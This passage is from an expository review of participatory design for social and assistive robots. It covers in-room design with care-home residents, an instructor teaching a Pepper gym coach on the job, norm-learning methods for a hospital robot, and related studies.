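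Projects of this kind often hold repeated sessions, but Hsu, Stafford and colleagues (2024) point out in *Give it Time* that earlier projects had not analysed what older adults learned from those sessions. Without that analysis, it's hard to know whether participants' ideas change because they understand robots better or because they have got to know the researchers.

### Designing where people live

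Most of the Indiana design work took place away from the homes where the robots would operate. *Situated Participatory Design* (Stegner, Senft and Mutlu, 2023) describes design work done in people's rooms, at a senior living facility in the American Midwest in the summer of 2022. Nine residents aged 77 to 94 and three caregivers took part. Seven of the residents were in assisted living, where staff help with tasks such as bathing and dressing. The robot, a Stretch RE1, is 141 cm tall, moves on wheels and has one arm that can lift 1.5 kg.

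The method has three phases. In the first, the researchers spent an hour with each resident. They filled in a card for each task the resident usually had help with, noting how often and when it came up, whether it was planned, who started it, and whether the resident would be comfortable with a robot doing it. Then they brought in the robot, demonstrated it, and chose a task that the robot could do and the resident cared about. The resident described how a caregiver would do the task, and the researchers wrote the steps on a worksheet. The resident then said what a robot should do differently and tried out the result.

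Worksheets like this help designers turn what people say into a specification. In 2021, Axelsson and colleagues published the *Social Robot Co-Design Canvases*, a more general set for designers and prospective users to fill in together. The sheets cover the problem to solve, the ethical considerations, and the robot's form and behaviour. The team tried them out on a robot that played online games with teenagers and on one that guided visitors round a library.

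An answer on a worksheet becomes a design requirement once it is specific enough for someone to build and check. "Bring me some ice" is too vague, because it leaves open when the robot should come and what it should do if nobody is in. By the end of Stegner and colleagues' study, the residents' designs covered such details:

| Task | What starts it | How the robot enters | What it does inside |
|---|---|---|---|
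| Deliver a water bottle | A set time, or a call from the resident | Knocks and waits for an answer; needs a key | Puts the bottle on the side table, chats a little and arranges the next visit |
| Deliver the mail | The mail arrives | Knocks or announces itself, then goes in | Takes the mail to wherever the resident is, with brief updates on its progress |
| Move a cup of water | The resident presses a button | Knocks and waits | Follows the resident's instructions, converses and offers more help |
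| Deliver a cup of ice | 4 pm sharp | Goes in if the door is open, otherwise knocks first | Hands over the ice, or leaves it on the side table if the resident is out |

The four residents disagreed even about how a robot should come through the door. Any single default a manufacturer chose, however polite, would annoy some of them. A robot that enters when no one answers could intrude on someone who is undressed but help someone who can't easily get up.

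In the second phase, the robot returned on two days for about fifteen minutes each time. Two researchers controlled it from out of sight, a method called *Wizard of Oz*. One steered the robot and the other typed what it said. The robot's microphone picked up the residents so badly that the researchers had to listen through the door.

### What the visits revealed

Some residents changed their designs little after the first session, but the others changed theirs substantially. One was initially confident that the robot should deliver the mail in silence. But on the first visit, it moved slowly and the layout of the apartment hid it from view, so the resident asked for spoken updates. After the second visit, the resident also wanted it to hold conversations.

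Another resident's robot was supposed to deliver the morning newspaper, but the paper arrived late, which made the robot late too. The resident decided that this was a poor job for a robot and asked for ice for an afternoon cocktail instead, an idea nobody had discussed at the first session. A workshop would have recorded a demand for newspaper delivery, and engineers might have spent months on it.

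A third resident could not say in advance what the robot should do once it was in the room. But when the researchers had it deliver mail in a trial at the first session, the resident started talking to it and giving it instructions. UTOPIA's mock-ups had helped the graphic workers in a similar way.

The visits also revealed practical obstacles. One resident had parked a scooter where the robot needed to go, another had a visitor, and a third could not hear the robot speak. Stegner and colleagues describe an earlier project in which designers found such problems late. Eftring and Frennert worked with older people to design a robot to reduce falls in the home, but did not bring the real machine into a home until the final trial. It was too big for some of the rooms, and people disliked the ramps it needed to get over door thresholds.

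Meeting the robot in person also showed whether residents were comfortable with it. One resident was curious about assistive robots and smiled when Stretch first came in, but became so distressed as it moved around that they withdrew from the study. In a questionnaire beforehand, this resident would probably have expressed support for the robot.

Other reactions were more encouraging. Two residents felt they had helped the robot with its task, one by holding out a hand to guide it and the other by warning it about a pole, and both were happy to do so. A third wondered about learning to use the robot and then teaching other residents. The Indiana patients had said they missed being useful, and the clumsy robot gave these residents a way to help. Designing it to need no help might remove part of what they enjoyed.

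A few residents preferred the robot to a caregiver for some tasks because they felt like a nuisance when they asked staff for help, while others preferred a person. All participants had volunteered and could give their own consent, so the study provides little evidence about residents with advanced dementia or those who wanted nothing to do with robots.

### Who has authority over the robot

In the third phase, the researchers showed the residents' designs to the three caregivers. One thought the tasks would fit her work perfectly. All three agreed that residents should be able to make requests, but they wanted some supervision of the robot. For example, a resident might ask for a food that could interact with their medication. One caregiver saw an ethical question in how to preserve people's dignity and choices while keeping them safe.

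If caregivers can block requests, a resident may design a robot to bring ice for a four o'clock cocktail, then find that it won't because a staff member disapproves of the drink. Stegner and colleagues kept residents and caregivers apart to avoid tension between them, and suggest that separate sessions can help resolve sensitive disagreements. This spares residents from arguing with people they depend on, but they also don't hear the caregivers' objections or get to answer them, and the researchers decide how to combine the two groups' wishes. On Arnstein's ladder, the residents were consulted about a robot that other people controlled. Residents would have more influence if they met with caregivers and had an advocate present, or if staff had to give reasons for blocking a request.

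### One robot for a whole life

People's needs also change over years, and neither a few visits nor a twelve-month project can cover those changes. In *Robots that Evolve with Us*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to design for them with modular robots, which have parts that owners can swap. Fifteen adults aged 21 to 32 and eight aged 66 to 81 each imagined one robot that would accompany them through childhood, adulthood and old age.

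The two groups attended separate 90-minute workshops. Participants first picked functions from written lists, so that appearance would not sway them, and then saw the matching heads, arms, upper bodies and bases. They put their robots together from stickers and could draw any missing part. Ten drew their own parts or altered the ones provided.

The older participants often designed for independence. A 73-year-old woman wanted a robot to help her get around anywhere so she could keep having adventures, as she did in childhood. A 71-year-old man designed a walking companion that would match his pace and share what it noticed along the way. An 81-year-old woman gave hers three interchangeable bases to keep her steady. Another woman didn't want change and kept the same design for all three stages of life.

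One participant, a 26-year-old man, designed his childhood robot without arms because he wanted it to do things with a child rather than for one. Participants also liked being able to replace a broken part without throwing away the whole robot, and some expected to grow attached to parts they had kept for decades.

Chen and colleagues' study is weak evidence about what people will want. The residents in Stegner and colleagues' study changed their minds within a few visits about how a robot should deliver the mail, so a young adult's guess about life at 75 is not very reliable. Several of Chen and colleagues' older participants found it hard to imagine a robot in their own childhoods. No children took part, and nobody built or tested a working robot. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their claims about lifelong use as hypothetical.

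Still, modularity is a sensible response to bad predictions because it lets people put off decisions until they know more. It could also let owners change a robot without going back to a researcher, but only if the manufacturer kept making compatible parts for fifty years and let owners buy or make others. If the company stopped selling the bases, owners could lose the ability to keep changing their robots, even if they wanted to.

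### From what people said to what robots did

None of these projects put a robot designed by its participants into continuing daily use. In Indiana, researchers turned the patients' words into drawings, but the robot they placed in people's homes was an existing product, Paro. *More than just friends* (Randall, Bennett and colleagues, 2019) reports that some of the earlier design requests changed as people in ten homes used Paro for a month. R-House, the Indiana laboratory that ran the project, reports in *Socially Assistive Robots* that daily use of Paro can improve symptoms of depression, although ten homes are too few to settle how large any benefit is. Paro could offer the company the patients wanted, but it couldn't do most of what they wanted from a companion, such as discussing the news or telling a man to control his temper.

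Collins, Henkel and colleagues (2024) continued the work with other participants, holding three sets of workshops with clinicians and people living with depression, and produced guidelines for a personalised therapeutic robot. Randall, Šabanović and Chang (2018), in *Engaging older adults with depression as co-designers of assistive in-home robots*, had included clinicians partly because they could advocate for the technology in their practice. Their involvement gives a design a better chance of reaching patients, but it also gives clinicians' preferences extra weight.

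Stegner and colleagues preserved more of what residents wanted, because the researchers who had heard a resident's wishes also operated the robot. When residents found its voice too quiet and too high, the researchers added a louder speaker and switched to a different, slower voice. But the researchers chose the robot's words and movements throughout, and they could understand half-finished instructions and improvise. The residents' approval would apply to an autonomous robot only if it could do the same.

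*Maximizing the Benefits of Participatory Design for Human–Robot Interaction Research With Older Adults* (Rogers, Kadylak and Bayles, 2022) describes the project that came closest to everyday use, by Rehm and colleagues. Drawing sessions in assisted living revealed a need for meal reminders. The team then built a prototype that took over this task from staff, which reduced their work and gave residents back some independence. The request was modest and easy to specify, which probably helped. To announce lunch, a robot needs only the time and the resident's identity, whereas the requirements for good companionship are much harder to specify.

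Larger projects can also go beyond drawings. *Participatory Design, Development, and Testing of Assistive Health Robots with Older Adults* describes how Gasteiger, Ahn and colleagues spent four years developing and evaluating a home robot meant to stabilise mood and improve cognition. Most workshop studies stop earlier, though. All 17 that Rogers and colleagues reviewed included focus groups, but only about a fifth had a phase in which anyone presented the resulting designs or prototypes.

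Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan (2021) argue in *LEADOR* that participation mainly breaks down after the workshops, when engineers usually write the robot's behaviour themselves or researchers keep operating it by hand. They propose that someone who knows the task, such as a therapist or fitness instructor, teach the robot while it works. With a companion robot at home, the resident may know the task best, and the participants at MIT had already asked to help with the programming.

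## A fitness instructor teaching a gym robot on the job

Teaching a robot while it works can capture knowledge that people have trouble putting into words. Winkle (2020), in *Expert-Informed Design and Automation of Persuasive, Socially Assistive Robots*, found that therapists could list what they noticed about a patient and what they might do in response, but struggled to explain how one led to the other. They talked about intuition and getting to know the person. An engineer who writes a robot's behaviour from such interviews has to guess at that connection, and the therapist may not see the guess until the robot is finished.

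*LEADOR*, short for "Led-by-Experts Automation and Design Of Robots", is meant to solve this by keeping a *domain expert*, a professional who knows the task but not robotics, involved throughout. Winkle and colleagues divide the work into five stages:

1. Problem definition: the team studies the place where the robot will work and what people there need.
2. Interaction design: the team and the expert choose a robot, decide what it will do with people, and settle how far the expert will stay involved in the long run.
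3. System specification: together they list the actions the robot can take and the information it can use, and design the tool for teaching it.
4. Technical implementation: engineers build all this, but leave open which action the robot should take in which situation.
5. Real-world deployment: the expert teaches the robot while it serves real users, decides when it is ready to act alone, and can start teaching again at any time.

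In the usual process, engineers would write the finished behaviour at the fourth stage. Building a robot that can learn the behaviour takes more work than a Wizard of Oz setup, and may be no simpler than writing rules. The method grew out of two earlier studies, one in a gym and one in primary schools, so those studies illustrate the method but don't test it independently.

### Designing the coach

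In the gym study, *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot* (2020), Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues used Pepper, a humanoid robot, to coach people through Couch to 5km, a beginners' running programme from Britain's National Health Service. Its three weekly sessions build up over nine weeks from short runs broken by walks to 30 minutes of continuous running. They chose the programme partly because treadmill running without music or video is dull, so a coach's encouragement matters.

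They designed the robot with a fitness instructor from the University of the West of England (UWE) in six sessions over five weeks, 12.5 hours in all. In one session, he led Winkle through a mock workout, choosing the robot's actions on a draft of the tablet interface and explaining each choice aloud. They then watched a video of the workout together to work out what he had been responding to. He also wrote most of the robot's lines.

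The running programme set when the robot told people to run or walk, but everything else was a matter of judgement. The robot could praise, joke, sympathise, mention the time left, comment on the runner's speed, ask how they felt, or lean closer or further away. It also had four styles: positive, challenging, sympathetic and neutral. In the challenging style it might say "show me what you're made of!", and in the sympathetic style it might say that even a bad run has its benefits.

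The robot chose between these actions using 20 pieces of information, each scaled to a number from 0 to 1. They included the runner's progress through the session and the programme, speed, heart rate, answers about how they felt, and scores on a personality questionnaire. They also included the runner's and the instructor's ratings of the runner's motivation. The researchers later dropped two measures of facial expression because the treadmill's vibration probably blurred the camera image.

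### How the instructor's choices became behaviour

At first, the robot gave encouragement only when the instructor pressed a button on his tablet. Each press gave the software an example consisting of the action, the runner's situation at that moment, and a reward. The software soon began suggesting actions, and the instructor had ten seconds to respond.

| What the instructor did | What the robot did | Reward recorded |
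|---|---|---|
| Triggered an action himself | Carried it out | +1 |
| Accepted a suggestion | Carried it out | +1 |
| Let a suggestion time out | Carried it out | 0 |
| Refused a suggestion | Did not carry it out | -1 |

Twice a second, the software compared the runner's current situation with the stored examples. For each type of action, it found the most similar situation in which that action had come up before, and calculated:

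expected reward = similarity × recorded reward

similarity = 1 − the average squared difference between the two sets of numbers

The software then suggested the action with the highest expected reward, provided that reward was above a threshold. Suppose the closest example of praise has a similarity of 0.97 and the instructor accepted it, while the closest example of a comment on speed has a similarity of 0.99 but he refused it. The expected rewards are 0.97 and -0.99, so the software suggests praise. It chose the style separately, in the same way, and combined the two. For example, a comment on speed meant "speed up" in the challenging style and "slow down" in the sympathetic style.

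When the instructor switched the robot to autonomous operation, it carried out its suggestions without waiting for his approval.

### What the gym robot learned

Ten people aged 26 to 60 took part, and one dropped out midway. Each ran with three versions of the coach: the one the instructor was teaching, the same robot acting alone, and a rule-based robot for comparison. The instructor had also helped write the rules for the rule-based robot, but he left out jokes and requests to speed up because he either could not say in general when they would be suitable or thought them too risky. A joke at the wrong moment could spoil a session, and telling an exhausted runner to speed up could be dangerous.

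For the first eight sessions, runners alternated between the robot the instructor was teaching and the rule-based one. They knew the two were programmed differently but not how. They then had 9 to 13 sessions with the taught robot alone. In the last phase, the taught robot ran autonomously for two sessions without the runners' knowledge, and then the rule-based robot returned for comparison. In *LEADOR*, Winkle and colleagues count 151 teaching sessions, 32 autonomous ones and 49 with the rule-based robot, but the original paper gives 28 autonomous sessions.

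When the taught robot acted alone, its mix of actions was very similar to the mix under supervision. It also behaved significantly differently (p < 0.01) towards two runners the instructor had picked out as needing different kinds of support, whereas the rule-based robot treated them almost identically. Since the same instructor had shaped both robots, this suggests that the taught robot learned something from his examples that he had left out of the rules. One runner said the taught robot had become more accurate, for instance in telling them to slow down when they were really tired.

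The robot did not learn when to speak. It produced a suggestion every time it checked the runner's situation, and only a limit in the code held it to one every ten seconds. For the autonomous sessions, the researchers lengthened the interval to 30 seconds to match the rule-based robot. Winkle and colleagues attribute the failure to the simple learning algorithm and the lack of an option to do nothing. The similarity formula probably contributed too. A situation that differed from a stored example by 0.3 on every measure would still have a similarity of 0.91, so the software could nearly always find a close match for some action.

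UWE Bristol's announcement, *World's first robotic personal trainer guides gym-goers through exercise programme*, said that Pepper had learned when to offer praise, but the researchers' own paper contradicts this. The university also reported that runners preferred the taught robot and performed better with it. The paper gives no performance figures, and by the final comparison the runners had spent weeks with only the taught robot, so familiarity may explain some of the preference. According to Winkle, the robot acted alone only late in the programme, with people the instructor had already coached, so nobody knows how it would have treated a newcomer.

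Teaching the robot on site made it easier to change. As the runs grew longer, the instructor asked for a cool-down at the end of each session. The researchers added one more instruction to walk, and over the following sessions he taught the robot how to behave during the cool-down. With a hard-coded robot, he would have had to describe the new behaviour to an engineer and wait for them to program it.

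### A robot that helps children play

The teaching method, SPARC ("supervised progressively autonomous robot competencies"), came from an earlier study, *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019). The researchers tried it with 75 children aged 8 to 10 at two primary schools in Plymouth, England. Each child played a touchscreen game about food chains and had to keep ten animals alive by moving them to the right food. A small humanoid robot, NAO, sat across the screen from the child and could offer encouragement, repeat the rules, or give a hint by moving an animal towards something it could eat.

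A psychology PhD student with limited knowledge of machine learning taught the robot. She had to choose from 655 possible actions, and the software described each moment of the game with 210 numbers. To make this manageable, she also marked on her tablet which parts of the game were relevant to her choice. For example, if she moved the mouse towards the wheat, the software could compare later situations using the mouse and the wheat and ignore the eagle.

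Each of the three conditions had 25 children. In the first, the robot gave instructions at the start and no help during play. In the second, the student supervised and taught it, which took a little over three hours in total. In the third, it acted without her, using what it had learned.

Children with either active robot found more correct pairs of animals and food than children with the passive one, and the autonomous robot did about as well as the supervised one. But tests before and after the game did not show that children with the active robots learned more. Children with the passive robot gained about 12 per cent of the knowledge they had lacked, compared with 11 per cent for those with the supervised robot and 14 per cent for those with the autonomous one, differences small enough to be chance. The study did not include a robot that acted at random or followed hand-written rules,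 and Senft and colleagues acknowledge that either might have done just as well.

This robot did learn timing. It congratulated a child about two seconds after an animal ate, as the student had, but it didn't use each action as often as she did. The gym robot matched its instructor's proportions but not the timing. One possible reason for the difference is that the game had clear events to respond to, while a 20-minute run has few. Another is that the student could tell the software what to pay attention to, whereas the gym robot compared every measure at once.

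The researchers had expected the student to have less work to do as the robot improved, but she accepted and rejected about as many suggestions at the end as at the beginning. Her diary helps explain this. The suggestions came too fast, and in the third session she was cancelling all of them to be safe. Much later she found the robot easy to control, but still tended to block its suggestions "even when they are valid". Each rejection counted against the suggested action, so the robot was learning partly from rejections that had little to do with what suited the child.

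The gym instructor was also still rejecting many suggestions when the teaching ended, yet he approved of how the robot behaved once it ran alone. In *LEADOR*, Winkle and colleagues wonder whether experts would have found the rejected actions inappropriate if they hadn't had a button for rejecting them. The suggestions may also have influenced what the experts chose to do, in which case the examples reflect the suggestions as well as the experts' judgement.

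### Programming without an engineer

People can also determine a robot's behaviour by using a programming tool themselves. In *Aligning Robot's Behaviours and Users' Perceptions Through Participatory Prototyping* (2021), Carreno-Medrano, Tian and colleagues asked 12 staff members at Monash University in Australia to design behaviours for the robot Pepper in a public place. Most had never programmed. The participants used RIZE, an interface for building programs from visual blocks, and a researcher helped each of the two groups with the software.

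One group chose a shopping mall and the other a tourist attraction, and both decided that Pepper should look after lost children. They built this behaviour in a simulator. A month later, 11 of them watched by video link as a real Pepper carried it out, with a researcher playing the child.

Participants' ratings of the robot's trustworthiness, reliability and likely success all fell significantly. Pepper followed its script regardless of what the "child" did, and some of its movements seemed abrupt and intrusive. Participants pointed out that it had no uniform or other sign to show a child that it was safe to talk to. They also worried about bias in its face recognition and about who would be responsible if something went wrong. About half of their comments were about the complexity of the situation, and only about a tenth were about technical failures or the limits of the tools.

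The second group tried to fix the behaviour by adding pauses and having Pepper announce what it would do next. The first group decided that no robot should handle a lost child, and instead had Pepper direct lost adults who approached it. Seeing their own design in action persuaded them to withdraw it, which a workshop that ended with drawings might never have done. But they had nothing to lose by withdrawing it, since no mall was planning to use the robot. The groups also included university staff rather than people chosen because they look after lost children.

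Language models now make the programming easier. In *Robo-Blocks*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which a novice writes a story about a robot with help from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model turns the story into a list of goals, such as having the robot greet someone, with hints about which programming blocks to use. The novice assembles the program from the blocks, tries it in a simulator and runs it on Misty, a small social robot. The model could have written the whole program, but the researchers wanted people to be able to see and change each step.

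Fourteen novices tried the tool in sessions of about two hours. Only five asked for help with their stories, but 11 used hints while programming. Eight combined the hints with their own ideas, four programmed independently and two relied heavily on the hints. The tool scored an average of 74 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

The main problem was that the model suggested things the robot couldn't do. One participant wanted Misty to go off every hour, and the model's hint was to use a timer block that didn't exist. Four participants got stuck on tasks this way, even though the researchers had described the robot's abilities to the model. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the tool also left out Misty's sensors, so the programs were fixed scripts that couldn't respond to anyone and would have had the same trouble with a lost child that Pepper had.

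Sato and colleagues did not compare the tool with ordinary block programming, so the study can't tell us how much the model helped, but it does show that the help can affect what people ask for. One participant abandoned his storyboard and let the model supply a new setting, characters and actions. His robot worked, but most of the ideas about what it should do came from the model.

### Whose judgement the robot learned

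The gym robot learned what one instructor thought his runners needed. His notes on them included "push her" and "challenge further", which are judgements about how much discomfort is good for someone, and a runner might disagree with them. Runners could use the robot's tablet to start a session, read subtitles and say whether they felt good, OK or not great, but not to turn off the jokes. The software recorded an answer of "not great" as a number, and the robot's response to it depended on what the instructor had done in similar cases.

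In *LEADOR*, Winkle and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the target users out of the design was a key limitation of both studies. They explain that the robots were meant to assist practitioners, so it made sense to design them with practitioners. The omission is harder to justify in the schools, where the researchers designed the system themselves without consulting pupils or teachers.

A better defence of the instructor's role is that the runners had volunteered for a demanding programme, and what someone wants 25 minutes into a run may not be what they want from the whole nine weeks. A robot that learned only from runners' reactions in the moment might learn to let them stop. The instructor also knew more than the runners did about avoiding injury, and he adjusted his teaching as he got to know them.

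This justifies giving him authority over safety and perhaps over effort, but it is a weaker argument for letting him choose the tone a robot uses with someone else. On Arnstein's ladder, the instructor had something close to partnership, since he could block any suggestion during teaching and negotiated the design with the researchers. The runners were at best consulted. They also did not know how far he was controlling the robot, because the researchers deliberately left this vague, which would have made it harder for them to ask him to change what it said.

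Winkle and colleagues suggest several ways to involve users more. Older people could teach their own robots at home, teenagers could teach robots that support other teenagers, and experts could teach openly, in front of the user. The gym robot's software chose style and action separately, so a runner could also have picked the style while the instructor controlled the rest. Choosing "sympathetic" would have ruled out both the jokes and the requests to speed up.

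The question would become more pressing if the robot were widely used. The researchers imagined a gym with a robot coach beside every treadmill and one instructor supervising them all. His taste in encouragement would then be the default for people he had never met. Those people would also find it hard to challenge, because it would be stored as past choices rather than as rules. The rule-based coach couldn't tell jokes, but a runner could have read its rules and objected to one.

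## Recording a community's norms in a form a robot can use

Explicit norms would be easier to challenge than the gym robot's stored choices, and a robot's designers could collect them from a whole community rather than one expert. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to do this, with a robot that assists hospital nurses as its main example.

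Such a robot has to know when to announce itself, when to keep quiet and whose permission to ask, and hospital manuals cover only some of this. Malle, Bello and Scheutz had pointed out in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that nobody had a solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. The method therefore begins by defining what a norm is.

### What counts as a norm

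An instruction is a norm only if enough members of a community both demand it of one another and follow it. Malle and colleagues write this as a formula with five parts:

N = ⟨S, C, A, Dᶠ, P⟩

| Part | Meaning | Example for a hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| S | The community | The staff and patients of one ward |
| C | The context | Delivering medicine to a patient's room |
| A | The action | Announcing yourself |
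| Dᶠ | Deontic force: how strongly people demand the action or its avoidance | 0.7, a fairly strong requirement |
| P | Prevalence: how far the community actually obeys | Nearly everyone who brings medicine does it |

Deontic force runs from -1 for the strongest prohibitions, through 0 for what is merely permitted, to +1 for the strongest requirements.

Norms differ from preferences in having deontic force, which means that people demand them of each other. Queueing in a coffee shop is a norm in this sense, while putting milk in coffee is only a widespread preference. A robot that learned only from what people do might treat the two alike, because both are common. Norms are also tied to particular contexts, unlike values such as honesty or loyalty.

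The definition doesn't specify how many people are enough. It also excludes a good rule that everyone ignores. If a ward's staff told each other to wash their hands but rarely did so, hand-washing would not be one of the ward's norms, and a robot given only those norms would have no reason to disinfect its gripper.

### Asking people for their norms

In the first of two experiments, 80 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, each looked at pictures of four places from a set of eight that included a library, a beach, a restaurant and a boardroom. They had up to 60 seconds per picture to type as many actions as came to mind. Some listed what one is "supposed to do here" (prescriptions), and others what one is "not allowed to do here" (prohibitions). Two research assistants then grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "read" and "read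 a book".

Participants produced an average of 3.7 to 7.4 norms per scene, with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions (what people must not do) than prescriptions (what they ought to do). The researchers took the ten most common of each type for each scene, which gave them 80 prescriptions and 80 prohibitions. Prescriptions depended more on the scene, with 70 of them unique to one scene, compared with only 37 of the prohibitions.

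The first figure is probably due in part to how different the scenes are. A beach and a boardroom have little in common, whereas a patient's room and a nurses' break room would probably share more norms. The gap between prescriptions and prohibitions is harder to explain this way, because both lists came from the same eight scenes.

On average, 77 per cent of participants wrote down a scene's most common prescription, but fewer than a fifth wrote down the tenth most common. People may well accept a norm that they didn't think of within a minute, so in the second experiment the researchers asked directly whether people accepted the norms.

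In that experiment, 100 participants saw one scene at a time and pressed a key to say whether each of 14 actions was a norm there. Half of the actions came from the scene's own list and half from other scenes' lists. More than 90 per cent recognised the scene's own prescriptions, and they did so quickly. They accepted prescriptions from other scenes about half the time, which suggests that prescriptions are less tied to one place than the first experiment implied. Acceptance rates for prohibitions all lay between 70 and 82 per cent, so the source scene mattered much less.

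Malle and colleagues conclude that a robot must know the prescriptions for any context it enters, because people will think of them at once and expect the robot to comply. This seems reasonable, but the participants were crowd workers judging pictures, not members of a community that was going to get a robot. The paper defines a norm as belonging to a particular community, so these answers cannot stand in for those of a hospital ward. A team building a nurse robot would have to ask the ward's nurses, patients and visitors. Malle and colleagues also recommend consulting training materials and hospital manuals, and interviewing the groups involved.

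Both experiments use the share of people who say a norm applies as a measure of its prevalence. But people often endorse norms that they break, and neither experiment recorded how people behaved.

### The norm base and the planner

The answers go into a *starting norm base*, in which each entry links a context to an action and a deontic force, such as required or forbidden. One entry might require the robot to be quiet in a patient's room. More specific contexts get their own entries. The robot should answer if the patient asks a question, and it should announce itself when it is delivering medicine. When an action has no entry for a context, the robot treats it as irrelevant there, which keeps the list short.

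These entries record only the context, the action and the force. The community is whichever one the team chose to ask, and the entries don't show how common each norm is within it. A norm that almost everyone on the ward follows could therefore look the same to the robot as one that barely qualified.

The robot then needs a way to act on its norms. An ordinary planner chooses the sequence of actions with the highest total reward. It is rewarded for reaching its goal, usually with a bonus for speed, but not for being polite on the way. Designers could add rewards for politeness, but it is hard to say how many seconds of delay a greeting is worth. Malle and colleagues instead propose treating efficiency as another norm with its own force, perhaps 0.3, and letting the community teach the robot how much it matters.

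The planner looks for a way to reach the goal that minimises the penalty for the norms it violates. A strong requirement can justify breaking a moderate prohibition, as when someone lies to save a life. The robot gets no reward for obeying norms, because it is always obeying countless prohibitions, such as not crashing into each nearby object, and would collect endless rewards for them.

### The Norm Learning Game

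The starting norm base will contain mistakes, so people from the community correct it by playing the *Norm Learning Game*. A teacher gives the robot a situation and a task, for example that it is at the front desk and a nurse has asked it to take Ms Jones her medication. The robot proposes a series of actions, and the teacher responds. The first version uses text, and Malle and colleagues were also building one in virtual reality. The robot can make three kinds of mistake, and each has its own correction:

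- It may misjudge the context. The teacher tells it where it is, or points out what distinguishes this situation from a similar one.
- It may be missing a norm. The teacher adds one, such as asking the chief physician's permission before picking up pain medication.
- It may give a norm the wrong force. The teacher says that one action is better than another, or describes the norm with a graded term. Earlier studies found that people largely agree on how to order such terms, from "suggested" to "required" and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden".

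In the game, the robot can learn that an action is unacceptable by proposing it, which harms nobody. This is especially useful for learning prohibitions. People rarely break their community's prohibitions, so a robot that only watched them would have few chances to learn what is forbidden. The first experiment also suggests that teachers will think of fewer prohibitions on their own.

### A toy example

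Suppose the nurse robot is outside Ms Jones's room with her medicine. Its norm base contains "be efficient" (weight 0.3) and, for this context, "announce yourself" (weight 0.7); both weights are invented for this example. The robot can walk straight in, which violates the second norm, or stop at the door and announce itself, which takes time and so violates the first. It proposes to stop and announce itself, because that violates the norm with the lower weight.

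One player, a night nurse, objects that Ms Jones is asleep. She creates a new context, "delivering medicine to a sleeping patient", and adds a prohibition on waking the patient, which she gives a force of -0.9. The two original norms still apply.

| Plan | Cost before the correction | Cost after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight in | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Stop and announce itself | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 |

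The robot now goes in quietly. If the nurse had rated waking a patient as merely undesirable, at -0.3, the penalty for announcing itself would have been 0.6, and the robot would still have woken Ms Jones. So what the robot does can depend on whether a teacher picks a mild word or a strong one.

Malle and colleagues don't give a formula for combining norms, so the simplest reading of their method is to add up the forces of the norms an action violates. But three norms with a force of 0.3 would then together outweigh one of 0.7, so a robot might skip something important to avoid several trivial faults. The example also assigns 0.3 to any delay, whether it lasts five seconds or ten minutes. A working system would need a better measure of how badly an action violates a norm.

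### Later tests

Malle and colleagues described the design in 2020 but had not yet fully tested it. Members of the group have since tested parts of it. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), a simulated agent learned to cross a grid of 50 coloured squares to a goal without entering squares of prohibited colours. Its teachers, which were also programs, either told it the right move or scored the move it had made. A mix of about 70 per cent instruction and 30 per cent scoring gave the best compromise between reaching the goal and avoiding prohibited squares.

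Human teachers also mix the two methods. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot how to behave in a healthcare setting, and 89.5 per cent both instructed it and evaluated what it proposed. They adapted their teaching to how hard the task was and how well the robot seemed to be learning. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners* (2024), Chi and Malle studied whether teaching a robot makes people trust it more. As the title indicates, it can, even when the robot learns imperfectly. Greater trust would help keep teachers involved, but it could also lead them to trust a robot that still gets norms wrong.

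The later paper *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* treats a set of norms as a reward function, whereas the 2020 paper had argued for making deontic force the common scale instead. A nurse could read an entry such as "announce yourself, 0.7" and dispute it, but she would probably find the weights of a learned reward function harder to interpret. None of these studies collected norms from a community, gave them to a robot and then had the same community judge its behaviour in a real building.

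### Institutions and a touring robot

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, store norms differently. They group them into *institutions*, which consist of roles, actions, objects and the norms that connect them. Their trading institution has one buyer and one seller. The buyer must pay, and the seller must then hand over the goods. A separate list, the *grounding*, specifies who fills each role and what serves as each object. For example, a small robot is the buyer, a woman called Sally is the seller, cash is the payment and a battery is the goods.

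Software can then check whether a sequence of events follows the norms. For example, a trade is valid if the robot gives Sally cash and receives a battery, but not if she hands back cash. Tomic and colleagues also used an institution to run a children's game. A runner moves between letters on the floor and says a word that begins with each, while a catcher follows. Two robots played first. When a child then replaced one of them, the researchers only had to change the entry for who was the runner.

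Anyone can inspect such rules, and a planner can guarantee that its plan satisfies them. But a plan must satisfy every norm, so all norms carry equal force and a robot cannot break a minor one to keep a major one. The researchers wrote the norms themselves, which was easy because trading and children's games have known rules. They did not settle how to combine institutions, such as a game and the school where it is played, which has its own norms. A care home's unwritten customs would be much harder to write this way without first asking the people who live and work there.

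In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) had a Pepper robot ask people what it was allowed to do in different places. They drove it to ten locations at Pennsylvania State University, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each stop, it filmed the room, guessed what kind of place it was and asked a person to confirm the guess or supply the right label. It then asked up to three randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to do things such as talk loudly, listen or walk around. Its guesses were right for four of the five places in a new category and four of the five in a familiar one.

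Pepper stored each answer as an interval that showed how certain the answer was. In the first library, it learned that quiet talking was not allowed and recorded this as [0, 0], a definite no. In the second, it learned that quiet talking was fine and widened the interval to [0, 0.5]. This is a sensible way to represent doubt about a single norm, but the two libraries may simply have had different norms. If so, the robot merged two clear local rules into a vague general rule.

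One of the experimenters typed the answers to Pepper's questions, so Pepper did not learn any community's norms. Limited to three questions per visit, it never asked whether it could walk around a library. It had already filmed two bathrooms to identify them before it learned that it was not allowed to capture images in one. Ayub and Wagner left having the robot act on the norms to future work.

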